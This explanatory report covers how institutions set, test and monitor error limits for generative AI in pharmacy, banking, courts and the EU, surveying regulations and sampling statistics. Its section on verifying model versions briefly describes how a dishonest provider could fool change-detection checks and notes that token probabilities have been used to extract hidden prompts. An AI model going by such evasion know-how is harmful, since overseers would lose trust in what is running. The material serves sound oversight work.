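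The monthly sample of 200 answers is a compromise, because detecting small increases in the error rate quickly would take far more grading. Three serious errors in the sample end the claim. This would happen in about 94% of months if the error rate had risen to 3%, in only about a third of months if it were 1%, exactly the limit, and in about 2% of months if it had stayed at 0.3%.

The threshold of 0.98 is too low for medicines with unusually costly errors. If a mistake about insulin costs 20,000 euros on average, the threshold is 1 − 20/20,000 = 0.999. Showing that answers about insulin are that reliable would take about 3,000 error-free tests, so the hospital would do better to send all insulin answers to a pharmacist.

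The limit on rewordings reduces the risk from repeated attempts. If one wording in 1,000 gets a false answer past the threshold, five attempts have about a 0.5% chance of getting one through. Someone with several accounts could still make more attempts, and the limit could also block a hurried nurse who rewords a question for innocent reasons.

The weakest part is the exclusion of kidney disease. Software can match medicine names against a list and detect "dialysis", but a nurse may write "eGFR 12", a laboratory result that indicates kidney failure. If the check misses it, the system gives the ordinary dose limit with high confidence, and the answer agrees with the formulary entry it used. The hospital can reduce but not eliminate this risk by requiring staff to confirm that the patient has no excluded condition, or by having the system state that assumption at the start of every answer.

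### Checking answers instead of estimating confidence

The pharmacy could use the model only to turn the question into a search, and have an ordinary program copy the dose limit from the formulary. The system could then no longer invent a number, but it could still select the wrong entry, such as slow-release instead of ordinary morphine tablets, so the screen should show the entry it used. For many of these questions, a search form without a language model would also work.

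Some engineers would argue that reliable checks make confidence figures unnecessary. Under the cost rule, they are right when the checks are also cheap enough. If an automatic check catches every error and costs 0.01 instead of 20, the confidence threshold for skipping it rises to 1 − 0.01/1,000 = 0.99999. No method described so far can support a confidence figure that high on open-ended questions, so the operator should check every answer.

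Formal proofs come closest to this ideal. A small program checks each step, however the proof was produced. In Khaitan and colleagues' test, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra greatly overestimated its chances of success, but that didn't make the nine proofs that passed the check less reliable. Its confidence was useful only for deciding which problems to attempt. But a proof checker does not confirm that the formal statement matches what the user asked, or that its unproven assumptions are true.

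Aviation practice gives this view some support. According to EASA's September paper, a tool may not need qualification (formal evidence that the tool itself is fit for use) if people fully and independently verify its outputs. If people rely on an output without such verification, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk.

The words "fully and independently" exclude many common checks. Unit tests cover only the cases someone thought of. A program that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year passes tests for 2000, 2023 and 2024 but is wrong about 2100. If the same model writes the code and the tests, both may contain the same mistake. Looking up a source can confirm that it supports a sentence, but not that the source is correct or that the answer includes every relevant warning.

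A check that misses some errors can still help a great deal, depending on how good the answers were to begin with. Suppose a check accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If the model is right 90% of the time, the error rate among accepted answers is

(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05) ≈ 0.6%

If a check passes every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, and the model is right only 10% of the time, then 31% of the accepted answers are wrong (0.045/0.145). A system that keeps generating answers to a hard problem until one passes will therefore accept many wrong ones. The operator needs to measure the error rate among accepted answers, and that rate holds only for questions of similar difficulty.

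DNV considers unit testing and formal verification inadequate for systems that can produce endless fluent but false answers. This objection is sound against certifying a language model in advance, but weaker against checking a particular proof or calculation after the model has produced it.

Many answers can't be checked independently when the decision is made. The outcome of a forecast isn't known yet. A summary may contain only true sentences and still omit an important one, which can be found only by reading the original. No program can establish that a legal strategy is wise or that a generated picture shows a rare injury accurately. The institution can then pay an expert to judge every answer, or rely on a confidence figure tested on similar cases whose outcomes are now known. If it can do neither, the task doesn't belong in a secure operating range.

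## What medical, banking, court and European rules require now

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), US banking supervisors, the federal courts and the European Union have issued or drafted rules on the reliability of AI outputs. None of these texts sets a maximum error rate for generated answers or prescribes a way to score confidence figures, so the hospital in the pharmacy example had no official figure to copy when it chose its limit of 1% serious errors. Most of the texts are drafts, non-binding or not yet in force.

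### AI evidence in drug applications

The most detailed text is the FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It applies to software that processes reports of side effects, for example, which is a job a language model could do. It excludes drug discovery. It also excludes office work such as drafting an application, provided that this doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study. The FDA recommends seven steps:

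1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, which is the model's role in answering the question, and state what other evidence will count.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to show that the model's output is credible in that context.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

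Model risk combines two ratings, influence (how much the model's output counts relative to other evidence) and consequence (how serious a wrong decision would be). The FDA gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a company wants a model to pick which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of spending 24 hours under observation. In the second, a camera system checks the fill level of every vial of an injectable drug.

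| | Sending participants home | Checking vials |
|---|---|---|
| Other evidence | None | Staff measure a sample from each batch |
| Influence | High | Low |
| Consequence | High | High |
| Model risk | High | Medium |

The lower rating for the vials depends on how well the second check works. If 1% of the vials in a batch were underfilled and the cameras missed them all, a random sample of 50 would contain none of them about 61% of the time. The FDA doesn't say how large the sample has to be for the model's influence to count as low.

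High-risk models should meet stricter performance criteria, but the FDA gives no figures and expects companies to discuss their plans with it early. Companies also choose the measure, which can matter as much as the limit. Suppose 2% of the trial participants would have the dangerous reaction. A program that sent everyone home would have a negative predictive value (the share of people sent home who don't have the reaction) of 98%, but a sensitivity (the share of dangerous cases it catches) of zero. The FDA lists both measures. A sensible plan would limit the rate of reactions among the people sent home, but the draft doesn't specify whether a limit of 1%, for example, is low enough when the reaction can kill.

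The FDA asks companies to give confidence intervals for all performance estimates and to explain how they estimated the uncertainty of the model's predictions. It doesn't say whether an interval should describe only the cases tested or similar cases too, a distinction that NIST's statistical report treats as basic. It doesn't name a score for evaluating confidence figures, such as the ECE or the Brier score. It also uses "calibration" to mean fine adjustments that make a model's output more accurate or repeatable, so a company could report that it had calibrated a model without comparing confidence with outcomes. The FDA suggests that repeatability studies may help to quantify uncertainty, but with a language model these would miss errors that the model repeats consistently.

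Some of the FDA's requests would be hard for a user of a commercial language model to meet. If a company builds on a pretrained model, the FDA asks which dataset the developer used for pretraining, and suppliers of the leading models rarely disclose this. Without that information, the company also can't easily show that its test data are independent of the training data. A more practical request is to test the person and the model together when a person will review the output. Steyvers and colleagues found that the two together can do worse than the model alone.

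If a model falls short, the company can add other evidence to reduce the model's influence, test more rigorously, add development data, introduce controls, change the modelling approach, or narrow the context of use. For models that stay in service, such as those in drug manufacturing, the FDA recommends a plan covering what the company will monitor, how often, and what would trigger a new test. Such a plan resembles the part of a secure operating range that defines when a claim ends.

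The draft is non-binding and would remain so in final form. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Covington, still referred to it as a draft in August 2026, more than a year and a half after it was published.

### Medical devices that contain generative AI

The FDA published that discussion paper on 18 August 2026. It concerns medical devices and has even less force than a draft guidance. The FDA asked for comments by 19 October and said it was not proposing any requirements. Covington thinks formal policy could take months or years. For AI devices in general, the FDA issued a discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance followed years later. In the meantime, companies had to infer the policy from individual approvals.

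The paper again rates risk on two scales: how serious it would be to rely on a wrong output, and what the software does, from providing information to acting on its own. A program that explains an insulin leaflet would be near the bottom of the second scale, and one that adjusts an insulin pump would be at the top.

The activity scale replaces the influence rating in the drug draft, and the two can give different results. Software that only provides information can still determine a decision if its users have no other information or stop relying on their own judgement. In the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, the AI only offered answers, yet people became far less willing to say "I don't know". A rating based on the software's function would miss this effect unless the developer also tested how people use the software.

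According to Covington, the FDA has not said how much testing each combination of activity and consequence would require, or how the combinations correspond to the three existing risk classes for devices. It also has not said which generative products count as medical devices, so the maker of a health chatbot may not know whether any of this applies.

The FDA doesn't appear to want a separate standard of evidence for generative AI. It asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the maker monitors it closely afterwards. Monitoring would help catch errors on questions that nobody thought to test, but patients would be exposed to those errors in the meantime. If a device gave 10,000 answers a month and its error rate was 3% instead of the expected 1%, it would give 200 extra wrong answers before a monthly check could reveal the problem.

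Many such devices will rely on a language model from another company. The FDA wants the device maker to evaluate the finished product and asks what contracts and technical controls could help the maker detect and respond to changes in the underlying model. A device maker would need to catch changes like GPT-4's loss of accuracy on prime numbers. Model suppliers could also choose to file information about their models with the FDA, which device makers could refer to with the supplier's permission. The FDA could learn more about a model from such a file, but the file alone would not prevent the supplier from changing the model.

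A device maker can also limit what the AI decides. In UpDoc, an insulin-dosing product the FDA cleared as K253281, a physician's instructions govern the dose, so the dose's reliability depends less on a model's confidence in its own answer. Even with correct instructions, the dose would still be wrong if a blood-sugar reading were recorded incorrectly.

### Bank supervision

Banks have checked statistical models against outcomes for decades. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and the other two main US banking agencies jointly replaced their 2011 guidance with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

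For the models it does cover, the guidance describes many of the checks that a secure operating range would need. Validation normally comes before a model's first use and examines its design, assumptions and data. Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what happened. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default. The bank should expect about 20 defaults. If defaults are independent, 35 would be more than three standard deviations above that. This comparison tests calibration, although the guidance doesn't use the word. Banks also monitor whether a model still works as customers and markets change. Experts with enough independence and standing to force changes should challenge the model throughout its life.

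The Federal Reserve sets no error limit even for these models. A bank compares results with its own thresholds and decides how strict to be based on the model's purpose and how much business depends on it. The guidance isn't enforceable, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can act if the bank manages model risk so poorly that it leads to a violation of law or unsafe practices.

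Under the same footnote, a bank's general risk management should determine the controls for any tool outside the guidance, including generative AI. But the exclusion leaves banks without a common description of good validation. A bank that uses a language model to summarise loan files must decide for itself whether to grade a sample of summaries, how many to grade and what counts as an error.

The boundary will be hard to apply where generative and traditional models work together. Suppose a language model reads a borrower's income from a pay slip and passes the number to a credit-scoring model. The guidance covers the scoring model, and validating that model includes assessing the quality of its inputs, so the bank would presumably have to check the incomes too. If the language model instead writes a recommendation for a loan officer, the guidance doesn't cover it, although the effect on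 the borrower could be the same. A probe that estimates whether the language model's answers are correct is harder to place, because it is an ordinary statistical classifier but works only as part of a generative system.

Two of the guidance's general principles would carry over well to generative AI. The first is that banks should test and monitor products they buy from suppliers, even when the supplier keeps the code and data secret. The second is that banks should assess risk across models that share data or methods. If a bank has ten tools built on one language model, a single flaw in the model could produce the same mistake in all ten.

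The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) announced the change in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), which also withdrew the OCC's handbook on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring. The agencies promised in the bulletin to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. That request would collect views from banks and the public, but would not itself provide instructions for validating a chatbot.

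### Evidence in US federal courts

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires a federal judge who admits expert testimony to find that it will help the jury or judge decide the facts, that it rests on sufficient facts or data, and that the expert used reliable methods and applied them reliably to the case. These conditions don't clearly apply when someone presents an AI system's output without an expert. For example, a police technician might run a facial-recognition program and report the match without knowing how the program works or how often it is wrong.

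Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying the same conditions to the AI output. The judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published a first version for comment in August 2025 and revised it in May 2026. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the new text, which would ordinarily require a party to call an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests and studies that show "a low rate of error". The party would also have to give its opponent reasonable notice.

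The party offering the evidence would have to convince the judge that the output is more likely than not to meet the conditions. This standard applies to the proof of reliability and does not set a minimum accuracy, so a judge could find a system unreliable even if a party proved beyond doubt that it was right 60% of the time.

The committee doesn't say what error rate counts as low, which depends on how people use the system. For example, if a facial-recognition program wrongly matches two people once in 10,000 comparisons, and the police compare one photograph with a database of a million people, the program will produce about 100 false matches.

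In a note accompanying the rule, the committee lists questions for judges, including whether the training data represent the people in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether evaluators independent of the developer have had access to it. These questions address distribution shift and the developer's control over testing. Judges should also ask whether someone can reproduce the output. A commercial chatbot might fail this test even if it is accurate, because its answers to the same prompt can vary even at temperature 0.

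The committee thinks judges should usually exclude a result if nobody can explain how the system reached it. A party could still get the result admitted by having an expert describe the system's training and show, for instance through validation studies, that its error rate is low. Nobody can fully trace a language model's reasoning, so admitting its output would depend mostly on measured error rates.

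Furman also discusses how an opponent could attack AI evidence at trial. Nobody can cross-examine a program, but the opponent could point to inconsistencies in its output, much as lawyers confront a witness with earlier statements. With a language model, this could mean asking the same question again and showing the jury the different answers. If the model gave the same wrong answer each time, this challenge would not expose the error, and the repetition might make the answer look more credible.

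The proposal drew two hearings and more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026). The Justice Department had cast the only vote against publishing it. The department argued in a 13-page letter that existing rules already cover such evidence and predicted "profound and non-salutary impacts on litigation", as reported in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Some commenters wanted to wait until AI evidence had caused real problems. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

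Other critics disagreed about the rule's scope. According to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group, objected that the first version could add new requirements for location data and surveillance footage, which courts routinely admit. Others objected that the rule covers only evidence whose AI origin is acknowledged. Critics also worried that the cost of experts could favour wealthy parties. In *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation warned that the rule would encourage parties to offer unreliable output by letting them present it without an expert. The revised text answers part of this last criticism by normally requiring an expert, but that strengthens the objection about cost.

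On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to publish the revised rule for another round of comments and to consult technology experts first. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. The experts met the committee in Boston on 15 October. According to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), they struggled to distinguish "AI-generated" conclusions from the output of ordinary software, so it was unclear when the rule would apply. The revised rule defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, which would seem to include even ordinary navigation software that predicts an arrival time.

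The rule was no closer to adoption after the meeting. On 3 November, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project on AI rules.

The committee has also drafted a rule on deepfakes, which are fabricated recordings or images that look real. That rule concerns authenticity rather than accuracy, and an authentic printout of a chatbot's answer can still be wrong. The committee has held this draft back as well, partly because only 15 of 931 surveyed judges had dealt with a deepfake challenge.

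Without a new rule, judges have to apply the existing ones case by case. Those rules already make lawyers responsible for AI errors in their own filings. Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking On AI Hits Pause* reports that a federal judge in Virginia saw no need for special orders on AI but warned lawyers to expect sanctions if they cite cases that don't exist. A lawyer can avoid that error by looking up each case, whatever the chatbot's error rate.

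### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union has gone further than the American authorities by making accuracy a legal duty. Article 15 of its 2024 AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, and many medical devices that use AI. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and which metrics they used to measure its accuracy.

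The Act sets no minimum accuracy, and Article 15 doesn't require a margin of error or a confidence figure for individual outputs. Suppose two companies sell software that sorts job applications, and both declare an accuracy of 95%. One tested its software on 200 applications and the other on 20,000. Their margins of error at 95% confidence would be about 3 percentage points and 0.3 percentage points, but a buyer who saw only the declared accuracy couldn't tell which figure was more precise. Article 15 also lets the provider choose the metric, so one company might count every application equally while the other averaged accuracy across job types.

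Other parts of the Act come closer to describing an operating range. Under Article 13, the instructions must state the system's intended purpose and any foreseeable circumstances that could change its expected accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also describe its performance for specific groups of people. Article 15 requires protection against manipulation, including tampering with training data and inputs designed to make a model fail. But a provider can meet these duties without stating how many attacks succeeded in testing or what share of cases the system declined.

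Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, so a general chatbot doesn't qualify merely because someone could ask it to rank job applicants. A company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose can legally become its provider. It would then have to declare an accuracy level itself, and would need its own test results for that purpose.

Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting one for accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2. Following such standards is voluntary, but once the EU has officially recognised one, a provider who follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Until then, each provider has to justify its own metrics and the level it considers appropriate.

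The Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, amended the Act to postpone its duties for high-risk AI systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

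## The testing and monitoring protocols still missing

None of these rules sets an error limit or a way to prove that a model meets one, so an institution that wants to rely on a generative model has to establish the model's operating range on its own. This takes nine steps. The statistics for most of them are well understood, but official limits, reference answers and proof of which model is running are mostly missing.

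| Step | Who does it | Exists | Partial | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the question and the error limit | The institution | A cost rule for choosing a limit | Draft guidance on planning a test | Official limits for specific uses |
| 2. Collect typical cases with agreed answers | Experts in the field | Sample-size formulas | Methods that save expert grading | Good reference answers in many fields |
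| 3. Test on data the developer has not seen | A neutral laboratory | Government-run hidden tests of three tasks | Plans for hundreds more | Neutral hidden tests for most uses |
| 4. Grade the answers independently | An outside evaluator | Corrections for grading errors | Best-practice guidance | A settled way to count disputed answers |
| 5. Release one named version | The vendor and the institution | Version names | Tests that detect a changed model | Routine proof of which model is running |
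| 6. Grade a sample of live answers | The institution or the vendor | Statistical alarm rules | Monitoring software | Agreed baselines and frequency |
| 7. Suspend the system at the limit | A named person with authority | Alarm rules | Each institution's own triggers | Agreement on who must act |
| 8. Report failures | The institution and the vendor | Incident databases | Medical device reports without AI details | Common criteria |
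| 9. Retest after a change | The institution | Aviation's list of what to repeat | Reuse of old test questions | A similar list for language models |

### Fixing the question and the limit first

The institution should define an error and choose the limit before it sees any results, because anyone who has seen them can pick a limit that the system meets. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) offers a general method for planning the test. NIST published this draft on 7 August and took comments until 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation designs its own assessment, using "Events" and "Tools" to produce data on "Blocks", which relate to what it wants to measure. In the pharmacy example, an event might be a trial in which nurses ask the system real questions, and a block might cover wrong doses.

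In *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, the consultant Larry Marks (2026) lists the four stages of NIST's draft framework: articulate and organise, define and construct, apply and measure, and synthesise and interrogate. The draft has no standard tests that every system must pass. Marks considers this a strength, because organisations tend to turn frameworks into checklists and then work towards the score. He cites the draft's warning about Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure can stop being useful once people make it a target.

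This flexibility makes products harder to compare, because two vendors may test on questions of different difficulty. Fixed tests are also less open to Goodhart's objection if the questions stay secret, since a vendor can't tune a model to questions it has never seen.

### Paying for correct answers

People can struggle to agree on grades even for everyday tasks. In a pilot called ARIA, NIST (2025) tested applications that planned meals, planned trips or discussed television series without spoilers. In 741 judgements on whether an application had broken its rules, annotators answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and couldn't decide 111 times (15%). NIST also lists 267 "calibrated" judgements, all yes or no, so more work on grading may remove much of the doubt. If pharmacists couldn't decide on 15% of a system's answers, whether it met a 1% limit would depend almost entirely on how the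 hospital counted those answers.

Expert grading is also expensive. At the pharmacy's 20 euros per review, with two pharmacists on each answer, grading the 945 test answers would cost 37,800 euros, and grading 200 live answers a month would cost 8,000 euros. One pharmacist could review 400 answers for the same 8,000 euros, so a hospital with fewer than 400 questions a month would spend more on monitoring the system than on having one pharmacist review every answer.

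Machine graders can reduce the number of correct labels that testing requires if people check some of the graders' verdicts. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) tested this on software-engineering sessions, using a guarantee about failures that testing has not revealed. Testers who relied on correct labels alone needed an average of 3,045 before they could stop. With an imperfect machine grader and human audits, they needed 896, though they had to run more sessions. A second method, which sent cases to people when the machine grader was uncertain, did not reduce the number of labels, requiring 3,297.

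Hospitals could also share the work of testing and monitoring if they used the same model version, documents and settings. In comments to the FDA, the medical informatics association AMIA called for institutions to share data to allow aggregate reporting, according to its *Washington Download* (2025). A pooled average could still hide worse results at one hospital with harder questions.

Hospitals think vendors should bear most of this burden. The American Hospital Association (2025) told the FDA that vendors must be responsible for the ongoing integrity of their tools, and that rural and safety-net hospitals may lack the staff for monitoring. The American College of Surgeons took a similar position, according to MedTech Dive's review of the more than 100 comments the FDA received. Vendors can spread the cost over many customers, but they also benefit when their own tools score well. A vendor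 could pay for the grading while an independent evaluator chose the cases and the graders.

### Hidden tests and outside graders

The US government has begun to run tests on data that developers can't see. NIST (2026) set out the plan for its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) on 24 July. Participation is voluntary and has two tracks. Data providers submit an original dataset and a task, and learn how leading models perform on that task. Model providers submit models and learn how their models compare with others on the same data.

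AITE started with three tests and results from a single model. All three use text and images as input and text as output. NIST's *AITE Overview* gives the number of trials and the score for each test.

| Task | Trials | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that confine electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Checking variants in human genomes | 10,000 | Average error rate |
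| Recognising public safety events in images | 3,000 | Detection cost function, which weighs misses against false alarms |

The genome test is large enough to give a precise result. If a model had a 1% error rate, 10,000 independent trials would measure it with a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points. NIST plans to publish measures of uncertainty with every score.

AITE doesn't yet test the text-only questions that most people put to a chatbot. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST intends to add language processing later. The plan has four phases and aims for hundreds of tests, but NIST gives no dates for the phases and will accept very few new tests in the first. NIST warns in its *FAQs* not to expect results on AITE's tasks to carry over to new data and tasks. A hospital would still have to test its own complete system.

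For tests outside AITE, NAAIMES's July 2026 best-practice document guides third-party evaluators through an evaluation step by step. It includes advice on capability elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Setting an operating range instead requires measuring how often the system fails when ordinary staff use it.

### Keeping to the tested version

Vendors offer names for fixed versions of their models, but customers usually can't check that the model behind a name stays the same. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, developed a cheap check for services that return token probabilities:

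1. Send the single letter "x" and request one token of output.
2. Record the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens, and repeat this ten times.
3. Collect a second batch later, and average each token's values within each batch.
4. Calculate the average difference between the batches over all n tokens:

S = (1/n) × Σ |first average − second average|

5. Shuffle the samples between the batches many times, to see how often chance alone gives a difference at least as large as S.

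The shuffling accounts for the small fluctuations that occur even when nobody has changed the model. An operator who checks every hour needs a strict cut-off, because a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 438 false alarms a year.

In tests on slightly altered versions of five small open-weight models, the method separated changed models from unchanged ones with an AUROC of 0.915. Repeating 100 algebra questions from MMLU gave an AUROC of 0.878. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year with the new method and $332 with the algebra questions.

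Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 commercial services every hour for more than four months. They detected likely changes at a rate of about 2.2 a year per service at Fireworks, 1.3 at Azure and 0.8 at Chutes, though the Azure figure is based on only two changes. If changes arrive at random and average one a year, a service has only a 37% chance of going unchanged for the full period of a 12-month operating claim. A detected change is a reason to retest the system, but many changes may be harmless, because the method also reacts to new hardware or software and doesn't measure accuracy.

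Most customers can't use this check. Only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned token probabilities. *API-TAIL* (2026) works from text alone and looks for individual answers that would be unusual for the advertised model. It reports that this can reveal a provider that sends a small share of requests to a cheaper model. But honest providers also use undocumented settings that change the text, so the test has to allow for them. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) concludes that no software method works reliably against a provider determined to deceive. It describes secure hardware, which can certify the code and model weights in use, as the most robust solution.

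Customers would benefit from access to token probabilities and notice of model changes, but vendors have reasons to resist. Researchers have used token probabilities to recover hidden prompts and details of a model's internal structure, as Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge. Vendors could compromise by returning probabilities only for a short fixed prompt, which is enough to detect most changes. A dishonest vendor could defeat this check by sending that prompt to the old model.

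The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, has tried to settle such questions by contract. In March it proposed a clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), for contracts that include AI. The clause would have set requirements for change management and performance, according to *AI for Government* (2026), an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring. Industry objected, and GSA published a narrower version in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the new version assigns separate duties to the companies that develop, host, adapt and deliver a language model, and lets contractors withhold source code, model weights and trade secrets. GSA asked for comments on whether the clause deals adequately with foreign-controlled models, where a change could covertly affect the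 government's outputs or decisions.

### What NIST found about monitoring

In March, NIST published a report on monitoring AI systems in use. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on three workshops and 87 papers. They divide monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service stays available, how people interact with it, security, legal compliance and large-scale effects on society. An operating range depends most on the first category, for which they list these problems:

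- Practitioners lack agreed performance baselines and thresholds for action.
- Correct answers for live cases are often late, expensive or unavailable.
- Gradual declines in performance are hard to detect.
- Some effects appear only after long observation, which requires extra record-keeping.
- Organisations lack good tools for comparing one model with another.

Other problems affect every category. Reviewing live answers can expose private information, and records may be scattered across several companies' computers. Monitoring also costs money and requires staff who understand AI. Workshop participants had not settled who should monitor, how often, or who should act on a problem. Their comments show what practitioners find difficult, but not how common each difficulty is. Rao and colleagues list these problems for future work and don't recommend a sample size, a threshold or a monitoring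 frequency.

Only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring after release, according to a review cited in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025). The paper calls for monitoring tests with stated rates of false alarms and missed problems.

Device makers oppose a universal requirement to monitor models after release. MedTech Dive reports that the trade group AdvaMed prefers existing quality rules, and that the Medical Device Manufacturers Association thinks "locked" models, which don't change on their own, may not need such monitoring. But users can still ask a locked model harder questions after its release.

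### How soon a monthly sample reveals a rise

Suppose a system's normal error rate is 1%, and the operator grades a random sample of 200 live answers each month. If the alarm goes off at c errors or more, the chance of an alarm in any month is

P = 1 − Σ C(200, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 0 to c − 1

Here p is the current error rate, and the average number of months until an alarm is 1/P. The table shows what happens if the error rate stays at 1% or rises to 3%.

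| Errors that set off the alarm | Average time between false alarms at 1% | Chance of an alarm each month at 3% | Average wait for an alarm at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 months | 94% | 1.1 months |
| 4 | 7 months | 85% | 1.2 months |
| 5 | 19 months | 72% | 1.4 months |
| 6 | 5 years | 56% | 1.8 months |
| 7 | 19 years | 39% | 2.5 months |

With a normal error rate of 1%, the pharmacy's limit of three errors would stop a sound system about four times a year. An alarm at five errors usually detects the rise within two months. It has about a 5% chance of a false alarm each month, and a 47% chance of at least one over a year. The two-month wait counts only full months after the rise, so slow grading or a mid-month rise would lengthen it.

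A second sample can prevent most false alarms. Suppose that when the first 200 answers contain five or more errors, the operator grades another 400 from the same month and suspends the system only if at least eight of those are wrong. At a 1% error rate, this rule would wrongly suspend the system about once in 32 years, and the extra grading would average only about 21 answers a month. At a 3% error rate, it would suspend the system after an average of 1.5 months, hardly longer than with the first sample alone.

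Smaller increases in the error rate, and increases limited to one type of question, take longer to detect. With the two-stage rule, a rise to 2% would take about five months to detect on average. If the rate rose to 3% for only one of three equally common question types, the overall rate would be about 1.7%, and even the first alarm would take about four months. Grading mistakes also delay detection. If graders missed 30% of errors, a true rate of 3% would be measured as 2.1%, and the chance of a first alarm in a given month would fall from 72% to 41%.

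### Suspending, reporting and retesting

An alarm is useful only if someone has the authority to stop the system and staff can work without the system. There is no common rule for when to act on an alarm. In 2025 the FDA asked what should trigger further assessment when a device's performance declines, but the trade magazine 24x7 notes that the request was for discussion and was not draft guidance. The American Hospital Association wants vendor standards that include performance measures, thresholds for further evaluation and a duty to keep users informed about performance.

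Institutions that want to report a failure face several databases with different criteria. Rao and colleagues also found that companies have little incentive to report incidents and that current monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. For medical devices, the American Hospital Association says the FDA's reporting tool has categories for malfunctions, injuries and deaths but none for problems specific to AI. The association suggests adding fields for an algorithm's stability and for differences between the training data and the patients a device serves. These fields could help the FDA tell whether several hospitals had the same problem.

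After a change, an institution could save money by rerunning the old test questions and grading only the answers whose content differs. If a tenth of the pharmacy's 945 answers changed, this would cost about 3,800 euros instead of 37,800. But a vendor that receives the questions through its service could keep them and train on them, so the institution should add new questions each time. It should also replace the whole set if the users' questions have changed.

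### A common format or rules for each sector

Organisations that commented on NIST's plans for a general testing standard disagreed about how uniform it should be. Hugging Face (2025), which hosts open models, wanted test results to follow widely used documentation formats or a new standard, readable by both people and machines. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading AI developers, asked for separate guidance on general-purpose AI that would build on existing international standards. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce favoured voluntary standards and guidance for each sector.

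NIST proposed a high-level standard that would not prescribe detailed methods. It plans to submit its draft to the international standards process, where NIST will have no more influence than a typical contributor. Some sectors already have their own frameworks. The US Treasury published one for financial firms in February 2026, with 230 control objectives, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group.

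A common reporting format could be combined with sector-specific rules. Every report could list the version, the number of cases, the errors, the abstentions, the grading method and the margin of error. Hospitals and banks would still set different error limits, because their errors cause different harm.

### Liability or human review instead of certified error rates

Another approach is to make vendors pay for the harm their systems cause. They know their models best and could choose the cheapest way to prevent errors, without an official setting a limit for every use. But this works only if people notice the errors and trace them to the vendor. Suppose each error causes 1,000 euros of harm and the vendor pays for one in ten. The vendor expects to pay 100 euros per error, so it has no financial reason to spend 150 euros preventing one, although doing so would save 850 euros overall. Monitoring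 records would help injured people prove their claims, so liability doesn't remove the need for monitoring.

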